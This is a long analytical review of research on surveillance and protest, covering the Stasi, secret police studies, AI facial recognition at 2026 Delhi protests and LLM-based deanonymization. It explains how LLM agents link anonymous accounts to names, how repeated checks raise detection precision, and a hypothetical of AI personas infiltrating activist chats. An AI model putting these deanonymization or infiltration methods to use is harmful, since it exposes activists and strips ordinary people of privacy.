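The largest networks of informers in Eastern Europe did not save the governments that built them, but that is not enough to show that surveillance fails. East Germany was stable from the 1960s to the 1980s, and what changed in 1989 was mainly outside the Stasi's control. Soviet tanks had put down the uprising of June 1953. In October 1989 several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers were still stationed in East Germany, but under Gorbachev they stayed in their barracks. A party leader in Leipzig who ordered a massacre would have faced the consequences without Soviet help.

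Romania complicates this explanation. It had no Soviet troops, and Ceaușescu's hold on power did not depend on Moscow. His government also used lethal force at once, yet it collapsed within a week of the first shots. But Romanians had heard on foreign radio that other communist governments were falling, which made them think theirs could fall too. Timișoara was also close enough to the border to receive Hungarian and Yugoslav television. Soviet withdrawal therefore helped indirectly to bring down Ceaușescu, and the revolutions of 1989 should count as one shock rather than several independent tests of secret police. Communist governments in China, North Korea and Cuba, which had never relied on Soviet troops in the same way, survived 1989.

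Both cases suggest that surveillance could not replace the willingness of soldiers and officials to use force. They also show how hard it was to remove every sheltered meeting place. Romania came closest, but a single congregation there was enough to start an uprising once people elsewhere thought they could win. It helped a lot that the congregation's members already knew and trusted one another. Secrecy played little part, since Tőkés had announced the date of his eviction in church.

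### Do secret police reduce protest?

Choulis and colleagues tested the question with data on 111 non-democratic countries from 1962 to 2010, covering 3,251 country-years (one country in one year). They counted a political police force as secret police if it answered directly to the ruler, kept its members and operations secret, specialized in political intelligence, and used violent methods such as arbitrary arrest and torture. To measure protest, they combined eight datasets into a single scale that reflects both whether protest happened and how intense it was.

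The study mainly compared years with and without secret police within each country, after allowing for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War. It found that protest was 0.27 lower on its protest scale in years with secret police. That difference is larger than the fall in protest in South Africa after its first multiracial election in 1994, when the movement against apartheid had achieved its main goal. The result held after accounting for other features of the security forces, such as the ruler's personal control over them. The estimate was less precise when the comparison was limited to years under the same regime.

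That weaker result is hard to interpret because governments often abolish their secret police when they are liberalizing or have just taken over from a dictator, and protest may rise at such times for other reasons. Choulis and colleagues also cannot separate the effects of surveillance from those of violence, because their definition of secret police requires both. Their finding supports the claim that secret police reduce protest, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the loss of privacy.

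Studies within single countries partly point the other way. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022, corrected in 2024) uses records from 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, a region of communist Poland. It compares the number of secret police officers in each municipality with strikes by the independent trade union Solidarity between 1980 and 1986, and with refusals to work "voluntary" Saturday shifts, its measure of sabotage. Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage.

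Surveillance may have provoked protest by making people angry and by giving them a motive to prove that they were not informers. One dissident who was suspected of informing responded with a public hunger strike. Sabotage may have fallen because Solidarity discouraged it, to avoid giving the government an excuse for violence.

But the secret police may have sent more officers to rebellious towns. To deal with this, Hager and Krakowski used an instrumental variable, something that affects the number of officers in a town but has no other connection with protest. They chose the number of local Catholic priests whom the secret police had corrupted, because these priests helped recruit informers and the Church decided where priests served. The method fails if corrupted priests affected protest in some other way, for instance by discouraging parishioners from joining Solidarity.

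In 2024 Hager and Krakowski reported that they had left the control variables out of one of the two stages of this calculation. Correcting the error reduced the estimated effect on protest from 0.154 to 0.038, which was no longer statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.05, the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction in protest to an increase of about 0.14. The sabotage result became stronger, going from −0.128 to −0.171. Hager and Krakowski note that the corrected estimates rest on only about 200 municipalities and that their other evidence still links surveillance to protest. But that evidence doesn't use the instrument, so it is weaker grounds for deciding whether surveillance caused protest or the reverse. The finding that surveillance reduced sabotage is now more secure than the finding that it increased protest.

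East German data on political imprisonment show a similar pattern. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, used survival analysis to compare how long counties went without a protest in 1989. Protest started significantly earlier in counties where the authorities had imprisoned more people for political reasons from 1984 onwards. Because these counties might always have been more rebellious, Steinert and Dworschak took account of the number of operational cases the Stasi had opened in each, but this measure misses any opponents the Stasi did not know about.

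They had expected former prisoners to lead the protests because of the contacts and respect they had gained in jail. Some took part, but interviews with former prisoners suggested that anger among the friends and colleagues they had left behind mattered more. Families who visited the prisons also brought back news of how badly the guards treated inmates.

These results can be reconciled with those of Choulis and colleagues. A secret police force may suppress protest in ordinary years while its arrests make people angrier, and they may act on that anger once they stop being afraid. The Polish and East German studies also compare more repression with less in countries that already had a secret police force, so they cannot show what would have happened without one. If this reading is right, the riskiest police work for a ruler is the visible kind, such as arrests. Unnoticed surveillance would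 cause less anger but would also frighten fewer people.

### Distrust that outlasted the Stasi

Lichter and colleagues (2021) studied whether the Stasi's informers still affected East Germans after East Germany ceased to exist. The Stasi's district offices decided how heavily to spy, while the central government set nearly all other policies. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, which could have different numbers of informers but be alike in most other respects. To rule out local reasons for heavier spying, they used only the part of the difference in informer numbers that reflected how many informers the rest of each district had.

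They followed people according to where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved. An average county had 3.8 operative informers per 1,000 residents. An increase of one standard deviation, or about 1.4 more per 1,000, had these effects:

| Outcome after reunification | Effect of about 1.4 more informers per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers (2003 and 2008) | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
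| Intention to vote (2005 and 2009) | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Monthly income from work | 84 euros lower |
| Share of time unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

The heavily and lightly watched counties in these pairs had not differed clearly in election turnout, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s. This makes it less likely that the Stasi had just sent more informers to places that were already distrustful or poor. But Sebastian Siegloch, one of the researchers, cautioned in ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages* that the Stasi alone could not explain the gap between eastern and western Germany. He mentioned the agency that sold off or closed East German state companies after reunification as another likely cause.

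Of these effects, the loss of trust matters most for private coordination. People who distrust strangers are less likely to raise a dangerous subject with them, so surveillance might hinder opposition even after it ends. There is some reason for optimism, since the effect is only a tenth of a standard deviation and East Germans overthrew their government when the network of informers was close to its largest.

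It is also unclear when the trust disappeared. Since 1992 people have been able to read their own Stasi files, and many learned that a friend or colleague had informed on them. Districts with more informers per resident had more requests to see files. Some of the damage that Lichter and colleagues measured may therefore date from these discoveries rather than from the years of surveillance.

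## What AI adds to monitoring

The Stasi collected far more than its officers could read, and any government that relies on people to read it all has the same problem. AI systems can now compare faces, match accounts and read conversations for much less than officers cost. To stop the bus drivers' strike, the police have to collect data, identify the people in it, link records about the same person, understand what people are saying, predict who will organize, and then intervene. AI has made some of these steps very cheap but has hardly changed others.

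*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) recounts how tens of thousands of students protested in the summer of 2026 at Jantar Mantar, a well-known protest site in Delhi, over a leaked medical school entrance exam. The Cockroach Janta Party, a movement that began as a satirical meme about India's ruling party, later called another protest for 10 October to demand the resignation of the chief election commissioner. Delhi's police used what they had learned from the summer protests to try to prevent the October one.

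### Collecting data and recognizing faces

Phones and cheap cameras made data plentiful well before AI could make sense of it. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that the US National Security Agency spent billions of dollars on mass data collection but, when it had to justify the programme to Congress, could point only to an $8,500 donation to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. AI does little to gather data, but it gives governments a reason to gather more because it can search footage that nobody would have watched.

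At Jantar Mantar, Inzamam and Kar saw AI-enabled street cameras, a permanent surveillance tower, several drones and a police van whose eight cameras matched faces to police databases in real time. *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes a video of a screen inside such a van. The screen appears to show protesters' names, matched photographs and the probability that each match is right.

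To pick someone out of a crowd, police used to need an officer who knew that person's face. Facial recognition removes that need for anyone whose photograph is on file. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that Delhi Police told India's Supreme Court they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the protest site in one week of July. The police denied building profiles of peaceful protesters who had no record.

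Police soon used the list, which had been made to find offenders in one crowd, to track who might join the next. The Pioneer's *Police step up watch ahead of October 10 protest* (2026) reports that senior officers told police stations to watch about 2,800 of the people on it and find out whether any were heading for the October protest. By the police's own count, only about a third of them had links to what Indian police call heinous offences.

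Facial recognition cameras still work poorly on covered faces and cannot identify people who are missing from the database. But masks may protect people less than they hope. William Tharien, a 19-year-old student, told Inzamam and Kar that police at a metro station picked out protesters by their bags or their style of mask.

### Linking an account to a name

People who organize online often use invented names. Identifying the person behind one could take an investigator hours, so the police had reason to do it only for important suspects.

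*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models could identify people from their anonymized posts. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the data. An AI agent then received a summary of each user's posts and searched the web to identify the author. It correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise declined to guess, so 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

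At that price, running the agent on ten million profiles would cost $10 million to $40 million. If a human investigator needed three hours for each profile, the same job would take 15,000 people a full year. At the experiment's error rate, the agent would attach the wrong person's name to about 740,000 of the profiles.

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model summarized each account, and software shortlisted the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. A model then picked the most likely match or none, and a stronger model examined that pair and assigned the match a confidence level. The researchers could control how often they were wrong by accepting only high-confidence matches.

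Lermen and colleagues measured the share of true matches found (recall) at a given share of correct guesses (precision). At 99% precision, an older method that compared attributes such as employers and cities had a recall of 0.1%. Shortlisting by similarity reached 4.4%, and the full procedure reached 45.1%. Recall fell gradually as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000, and they project about 45% with a million.

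The researchers caution that their test profiles were much easier to identify than most. Someone who links to their own LinkedIn page is not trying to hide, and probably mentions jobs and places more freely than a careful organizer would. When the only evidence was what people had said about films in different Reddit forums, the method identified just 2.8% of users at 99% precision. But users were easier to identify when they had disclosed more. At 90% precision, the method identified 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

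Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on 33 scientists who had reason to expect anonymity, since the AI company Anthropic had removed some identifying details from their interviews before publishing them. As far as the researchers could tell, the agent named nine correctly and gave the wrong name for two. The researchers used models such as GPT-5.2 for the LinkedIn matching. By late 2026 these were well behind the best available, so a government repeating these tests would probably get better results.

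### Reading what people write

Suppose ten million people each send 40 messages a day. An officer who could skim 1,000 an hour would get through 8,000 in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take 50,000 officers. Police could search for keywords instead, but the search would miss drivers who call their strike "the wedding" and might flag people who are planning real weddings.

A language model reads messages in context. It could notice that nobody in the drivers' group ever mentions a bride, and it could answer questions such as which drivers have asked their colleagues about money for a strike. The police would then be limited mainly by their access to the messages, which encryption can deny them. A model also can't read a conversation people hold in a canteen without their phones.

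Telangana Today's *Jantar Mantar protest fallout* (2026) reports that after the July protest, Delhi's police commissioner ordered detailed intelligence on protesters' organizers, funding and local contacts. *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India's Preemptive Policing Crackdown* (Sinha, 2026), an opinion piece that draws on reporting in *The Hindu*, says intelligence units then tracked at least 200 public and semi-private groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram. They used these groups to compile a list of about 500 organizers and a separate watch list of about 100 independent reporters. Delhi's police had used such records to reconstruct networks after riots in 2020, but this time they used them before the protest took place. It is unclear how much of the reading was done by AI, and a team of officers could have followed 200 groups by hand.

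Even a reader who understands every word may misjudge what the writer intends to do. In December 2025 an intelligence centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department warned other US police agencies that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the evidence included an internet user's wish to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The intelligence centre admitted that it had no specific information about any plan to attack data centres in the area, but it still listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning disruptive uses of the constitutional rights to speech and assembly, as an indicator of risk. Officers can make this kind of mistake with ordinary searches,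 but AI would let them make it about far more people.

### Predicting who will organize

If the police want to catch the drivers before they have agreed on anything, they have to predict who will organize. This is difficult because organizers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10 million people are organizers, and that a detector is 99% accurate both ways, so that it flags 99% of organizers and clears 99% of everyone else. The share of flagged people who really are organizers is:

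*share* = (*π* × *s*) / (*π* × *s* + (1 − *π*) × *f*)

Here *π* is the proportion of organizers in the population (0.0001), *s* is the proportion of organizers the detector flags (0.99), and *f* is the proportion of other people it flags by mistake (0.01). The detector flags 990 organizers and 99,990 other people, so about 1% of the people it flags are organizers.

This calculation is a common reason for thinking that mass surveillance cannot find organizers, but it describes a single check. The police could run a second check on the people whom the first one flagged, and then a third. If every check were 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the others, the results would be:

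| Checks passed | Organizers still flagged | Other people still flagged | Share who are organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Two | 980 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Three | 970 | 10 | 99% |

The second check could be a closer reading of each flagged person's messages and contacts. Lermen and colleagues paid up to $4 a person for a different task. At that price, checking everyone flagged would cost about $400,000. Their results suggest that second checks can be worth the money, since careful reasoning about shortlisted accounts raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1%.

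Real checks would not be independent, because a labour lawyer, a journalist or an organizer's sister may look like an organizer however often a model examines the same messages. If 5% of the people wrongly flagged by the first check were also flagged by every later one, only 14% of those left after two checks would be organizers, and a third check would raise this to 16%. Rereading the messages would not help much more, and the police would need evidence from another source, such as an informer or a search.

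A detector can also do a lot of damage while missing most organizers. Lermen and colleagues found that their method still had about 9% recall at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match, which is as rare as the organizers in this example. Account matches are easier to verify than predictions of behaviour, so a detector of organizers might do worse. But if it had a 9% chance of finding each organizer, independently of the others, it would find at least one member in 61% of groups of ten. If the members of a group all know one another, finding one could be enough to expose everyone.

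How many mistakes a government will accept depends on what it does to the people it flags. Jailing 100,000 people to catch 990 organizers would be expensive and make many enemies, while warning them by telephone would cost very little. In the earlier example based on Xu's theory, arrests were worthwhile for the government once more than one in five caught a radical. Two independent checks would be accurate enough to meet that standard, but a single check would fall far short.

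### Acting on the results

In the days before the October protest in Delhi, officers did a lot of old-fashioned police work. *Train detentions, PG meetings* (Mehrotra and Rout, 2026) collects accounts of telephone warnings, home visits and detentions from across the country. Officers also checked hotel registers, according to Hindustan Times' *Deployment, detention, surveillance* (2026). The Pioneer reports that senior officers told local police to check bus bookings and to ask universities and the owners of student lodgings to keep students away.

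Police then detained more than 5,000 people, according to Sinha, taking some from their homes before dawn and others from trains and arriving flights. The operation involved more than 35,000 security personnel, or about seven for every person detained. AI can help choose whom to telephone, and could even make the call, but people still had to carry out the detentions in person.

The police detained about ten people for every organizer on their list. Most of the detainees were trying to reach the capital, so many of them presumably planned to protest and had not been mistaken for someone else. A government willing to stop everyone heading for a square has less need to predict who will lead the protest there.

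### Uses elsewhere

*The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (October 2026), a report by the London-based campaign group Privacy International, covers democracies as well as dictatorships. Its examples of spyware, software that secretly copies what is on a phone, come from Egypt, Sudan, Saudi Arabia, Poland, Greece and the US immigration authorities. The group's summary, EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe*, adds that governments use facial recognition to track protesters and sometimes ban face coverings to make it work better. The US State Department examines student visa applicants' social media, and authorities in Colombia, Britain and Mexico have used social media to monitor protesters.

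Most of these tools gather data or identify people, and several do not need AI. Spyware can copy years of messages and switch on a microphone without AI. But a police force that has copied the phones of a thousand activists still needs to read their contents, and language models make reading them much cheaper.

Colombia's government responded to protesters' calls for police reform with some new regulations. According to Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting*, these did not curb surveillance, and one from 2023 requires the authorities to collect information and produce intelligence reports while people are still planning a demonstration.

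In France, students began protesting in September 2026 over teacher shortages and decaying school buildings, and the yellow vests, a protest movement, joined them in October. In the opinion piece *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*, Mushro (2026) writes that the government put spyware on organizers' phones, had apps taken down and used cameras whose software scans crowds for "violent events". As Mushro describes them, these cameras detect incidents, unlike the van in Delhi, which was used to identify people by name. The interior ministry counted 550,000 people at 110 marches on 17 October. The police could read the public map that participants had used to coordinate the marches, and spyware gave the government access to what organizers had chosen not to post there.

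### AI informers

Ball imagines AI systems that pose as activists, a next step that none of these accounts describes. In his scenario, which he labels hypothetical, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas in different US cities and gives each one months of ordinary posts. The personas gain the trust of activists, join their groups on Signal and Telegram, and report meeting places and careless remarks. The government matches usernames to real identities and loads the activists' faces into its recognition systems before anyone reaches the street.

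Ball argues that all the technology for this already exists and is widely used, and that only policy and budgets prevent it. Several parts of the scenario have real counterparts. Delhi's police tracked chat groups and watched for known faces, and Lermen and colleagues matched accounts to names. The personas are plausible, since current models can keep up a conversation for months, but that does not show that any government uses them against activists.

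If governments did use AI personas, they would avoid the trouble the Stasi had recruiting and managing informers. The personas need no persuading, and software can run thousands at once.

An AI persona cannot meet people face to face, however. In 2019 the Catalan protest movement Tsunami Democràtic used an app that worked only after an existing member had scanned a new member's code, and then sorted people into small local cells. If members scanned codes only for people they had met, an AI persona could not join without a human's help. Spanish police instead asked GitHub, which hosted the app, to block it, and GitHub removed it. Citizen Lab later found that someone had used spyware to target at least 65 people connected with Catalan independence.

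Fear of AI personas could also harm groups that no persona has joined. A member who suspects that software runs half the accounts in a chat may say nothing, just as rumours of an informer silenced groups in East Germany. Groups can address this by admitting only people whom members know personally, but they then grow more slowly.

### Can better AI solve the prediction problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that every ruler who uses AI to predict dissent faces a "calibration dilemma". If the threshold for flagging people is low, the state punishes the innocent, angers the public and has trouble finding real threats among the false alarms. If the threshold is high, the state misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects and at sorting leads for officers to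 review. But they doubt that it can find unsuspected opponents among millions of ordinary people, and they think better AI will not remove the dilemma.

Part of their case is that when targets are rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. They are right that some trade-off between false alarms and missed targets will always remain, but a better system makes fewer errors, and repeated checks can reduce them sharply. They also expect alerts to pile up while human analysts review them. By late 2026, AI agents could work in large teams and often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so they could do much of that reviewing.

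Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that citizens adapt. Once people learn which words or movements attract attention, they change them, and a system trained on their earlier behaviour goes out of date. Language models have weakened this defence because they can often interpret new slang from context, and an analyst can redirect them with a one-sentence instruction. Leaving phones at home still works, but organizing only in person is slow, which gives the police more time to discover a group.

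Finally, they argue that officials distort the data. Local officials hide unrest when their superiors want calm, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. A central government could avoid some of this by having AI read citizens' messages directly, but more accurate software would not stop officials from abusing the system. During the pandemic, for example, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest.

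The examples from China and Iran support a somewhat different conclusion from the one Anastasopoulos and Lian draw. They describe "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people revolt and then abruptly loosens it, as China did after protests against its pandemic lockdowns in late 2022. The protesters were angry about the lockdowns themselves, so the case shows that harsh control can provoke revolt even if nobody's predictions are wrong. In Iran, the state used street cameras to look for women who broke the dress code, but women kept breaking it, and the state's difficulty was punishing so many of them. Cameras also could not prevent the mass uprising of January 2026, which the government survived by killing people, perhaps more than 30,000.

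The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks that surveillance in China depends more on people than on machines. In the interview *Minxin Pei* (Cheung, 2024), he estimated that the country has up to 15 million informants, or about one for every 94 people, which is close to the Stasi's ratio. China's mass surveillance programmes cover a little under 1% of the population, about the same share that the detector in the earlier example flagged on its first check. Pei said that a rise in that share from 1% to 2% might overwhelm the system, and that it watches known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones. The equipment is also expensive to maintain, he said, partly because dust keeps covering the cameras, and a mask or some aluminium foil around a phone can defeat it. Even so, he thought that technology had made the Chinese system far more effective than the Stasi, since police in Shanghai can locate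 a traveller from Beijing as soon as their phone is on.

Pei was speaking in March 2024, and AI has since weakened some of these limits. Language models can read posts by people who are not on any watch list, so they might find opponents the police did not know about, though with the errors described above. Reviewing another 1% of China's population, about 14 million people, would cost $14 million to $56 million at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid. Visiting or following that many more people would still take an enormous number of officers.

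Informants also hear things that no device records. Pei counts taxi drivers among the people who inform for China's police. A driver can report what passengers say while their phones are switched off, and AI can do this only if the taxi has a microphone.

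## What digital surveillance has done to protest so far

Chinese police have been buying facial recognition software for more than a decade, so researchers can check whether it has reduced unrest. Experiments in China, Kazakhstan and Switzerland have also tested how people behave when reminded that a computer may be watching. The results suggest that digital surveillance discourages protest, but most of the measured effects are modest, and the best evidence is about AI that is older and weaker than what police can buy now.

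### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used a global database of news reports to find 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with companies that make facial recognition software. Police and other security agencies had signed about 28,000 of those deals. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

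Comparing protest in places with more and less of this software would be misleading, because police buy more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, security agencies there bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Places with a lot of software could therefore have a lot of protest even if the software reduced protest.

Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather, which can make protest easier or harder and which no official controls. They took 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and let a statistical procedure pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. This gave them a score for how far the weather in each prefecture favoured unrest in each quarter. They could then ask whether equally favourable weather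 led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. Their main estimate was:

*U* = 0.918 × *W* − 0.008 × *A* − 0.227 × *W* × *A* + other factors

Here *U* is unrest, *W* is how favourable the weather was, and *A* is the amount of facial recognition software that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount of software (*A* = 0), a one-unit improvement in the weather raised unrest by 0.92. With one standard deviation more software (*A* = 1), the same improvement raised it by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the software, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

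In average weather (*W* = 0), an extra standard deviation of software was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, or about 0.15 fewer episodes a quarter in prefectures that averaged 2.4, well short of a 25% fall. The places with the most cameras and software combined even had more unrest than others in such weather, probably because police bought the equipment when they saw trouble growing. The software seems to have mattered mainly when conditions for protest were good.

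Two checks support the idea that police software caused the difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not weaken the link between weather and unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern, well-run local governments. Past unrest did not weaken the link either, which counts against the possibility that earlier crackdowns had left people too frightened to protest.

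However, only the weather was random. Police chose how much software to buy, and they may have recruited informers or changed their tactics at the same time. The main result also narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, although it passed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for population. Their data cover only episodes that reached the news, so a circle of organizers that police broke up before it acted in public would not appear. Only a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats.

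The study also can't show whether the software frightened people into staying at home or helped the police arrest them, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. They think that repression and innovation reinforce each other. In the two years after a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for commercial customers. The contracts that followed unrest thus helped pay for better AI, some of which the police could buy later.

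These purchases ended in 2019, when software could identify faces but could not follow a conversation among bus drivers planning a strike. HRIC (2026), a human rights group that monitors China, reports that the Chinese company Geedge Networks is developing AI that combines people's internet use, locations and phone records to assess their "political risk" before they have done anything in public. If such tools work, the estimates from 2014 to 2020 may understate the effect of police surveillance today.

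### Expecting to protest alone

Surveillance can deter people who are not afraid for themselves if they think everyone else will be afraid. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, tested this on 539 students at two Chinese universities. The students imagined that their university had moved them from a new dormitory to a run-down one and refused to refund the difference in rent. In this scenario, other students were planning to complain to the Ministry of Education, and anyone who joined them risked interrogation and a mark on their record.

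Xu told some of the students that the university was using student informers, others that it was monitoring them digitally, and the rest that it did not know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading this. The changes below are relative to the students who heard that nobody was watching:

| Outcome | Average answer | Effect of informers | Effect of digital surveillance |
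|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | no clear change |
| Willingness to join the complaint (1–4) | 2.3 | no clear change | −0.28 |
| Share of other students expected to join | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |

Digital surveillance damaged students' trust far less than informers did, but it lowered their expectations of turnout by almost as much. Those expectations could decide whether a protest happens. A student willing to join if a third of the dormitory did would normally expect about 44% to join, which is enough. Under digital surveillance, the same student would expect only about 28% and stay out. Xu's statistical analysis also suggests that surveillance discouraged students mainly by changing what they expected others to do, rather than by making them less trusting.

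The Stasi's informers left distrust that researchers could still measure decades later, and secret police have sometimes provoked the protests they were supposed to prevent. If software deters people without angering them as much as informers and secret police do, governments can expand it with less resistance.

The gap between the two methods may be smaller in reality. Xu's description of the informers stressed betrayal and personal gain, which would put most people off. The complaint was also made online, where a computer would detect it more easily than a roommate would. Digital surveillance made students less willing to express discontent online but had almost no effect on what they would say in front of fellow students, so bus drivers under the same kind of monitoring might still complain in the canteen.

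Xu found a similar pattern outside the experiment. On 12 August 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online surveillance and censorship in China rose about tenfold. A national survey was already under way, so Xu could compare internet users interviewed just before the disaster with those interviewed just after. The later group had less confidence that the law protected their right to criticize the government, and more of them expected officials to obstruct petitions. Their trust in other people was not clearly different. But they may have been reacting to deleted posts more than to surveillance, and people who lose confidence in a right may still protest.

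### Chilling effects and how long they last

Penney shares Schneier's worry that people who feel watched censor themselves. He looked for this chilling effect on Wikipedia after June 2013, when leaks revealed how widely the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. He counted more than 81 million views of 48 articles on privacy-sensitive topics and found that readership dropped significantly after the news broke, even though reading the articles was legal and nobody had threatened the readers. Penney's later work explains chilling effects as a form of social conformity, in which people who feel watched do what they think others expect of them.

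Experiments find smaller effects than this might suggest. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (2026), Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. A reminder that the government could access their online activity made them about 3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive political questions. Because everyone in the survey already lived under surveillance, this result measures only the caution that the reminder added. The effect was about 6 points among people who followed foreign media and less than 1 point among those who did not. If the people who know most about politics are also the most likely to organize, the small average could hide a larger effect on those who matter most to an opposition.

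Karpa also assured some participants that encryption would keep their answers confidential, but this made no detectable difference. People who have learned to be careful may not relax just because a stranger tells them a channel is safe.

Chilling effects may also be short-lived. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, contacted 827 Swiss internet users 19 times over six weeks and, at random, showed them accounts of how governments and companies collect data. People felt less comfortable searching, giving opinions and sharing personal details online just after reading one. But those who read more accounts over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than those who read fewer.

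The clearest evidence that surveillance's effect on compliance fades comes from *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025), which studied two Chinese surveillance projects that happened to begin around the time of two national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more likely to comply with the state's everyday rules, but the effect shrank as they got used to being watched and revised their guesses about what would happen if they disobeyed. Adding more surveillance did not restore the early increase in compliance.

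Fear of being caught organizing a strike may not fade the same way. Someone who breaks a minor rule in front of a camera and hears nothing learns that the camera is fairly harmless. Very few people test the police by organizing a strike, and if one of them were arrested, their friends would learn that the surveillance is dangerous. Beraja and colleagues found that software police had accumulated over several years still seemed to weaken unrest. Everyday compliance may therefore fade while the deterrent to open opposition lasts. The deterrent would probably last longest where the police act on what they see, which AI can make easier by sending out warnings automatically.

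In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Chen and Zhan conclude that surveillance that goes too far may provoke resistance. They asked more than 2,000 people in China about four increasingly intrusive measures, starting with cameras in public areas. Xu's finding that digital surveillance causes little resentment may therefore hold only for surveillance that people hardly notice.

### How boldness sustains dissent

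People differ in how much they will risk to say what they think. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model of how these differences affect a government's attempts to silence critics. Each person in the model wants to express a certain amount of dissent, between 0 and 1, and has a level of boldness, which is how much acting on that wish matters to them compared with avoiding punishment. The government notices an act of dissent with probability:

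*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × *a*

Here *ν* is the level of surveillance and *a* is the strength of the dissent, so strong dissent is easier to notice than mild dissent.

Suppose a driver wants to express dissent of 0.5 and has a boldness of 1.5, so speaking out is worth 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to her. The government tolerates no dissent and gives everyone it catches a punishment of 1. If surveillance is 0.2, the chance that it catches her is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Her expected punishment is also 0.6, which is less than 0.75, so she speaks. If surveillance rises to 0.6, her expected punishment rises to 0.8 and she keeps quiet. A driver with a boldness of 2 would still speak, because speaking is worth 1 to her.

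The pattern changes when punishment is proportional to the offence. Mild critics then say what they think, because they are hard to spot and risk little, while the angriest people tone down their criticism. Daymude and colleagues give the example of "lying flat", a 2021 Chinese meme that rejected the culture of overwork and stayed mostly online, where the stakes were low.

Daymude and colleagues also simulated a government that rules 100,000 people and adjusts its policy by trial and error. It tries to limit both dissent and the amount of punishment it has to carry out. In one run, the government starts out with little tolerance, but its surveillance and punishments are too weak to stop people from saying what they think. Strengthening them right away would mean punishing nearly everyone, so the government gradually becomes more tolerant until it allows all dissent. It then lowers its tolerance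 a little at a time while increasing surveillance and punishment. Most people comply at each step, and once few critics are left, the government can punish severely without having to punish many people.

This often failed when people were bold enough and wanted a moderate amount of dissent. In those cases, the government almost never found a policy that silenced them within 10,000 rounds of adjustment, or at least 27 years, since each round represents days or weeks. Daymude and colleagues conclude that open dissent early on, despite threats, may deter a government from becoming more extreme.

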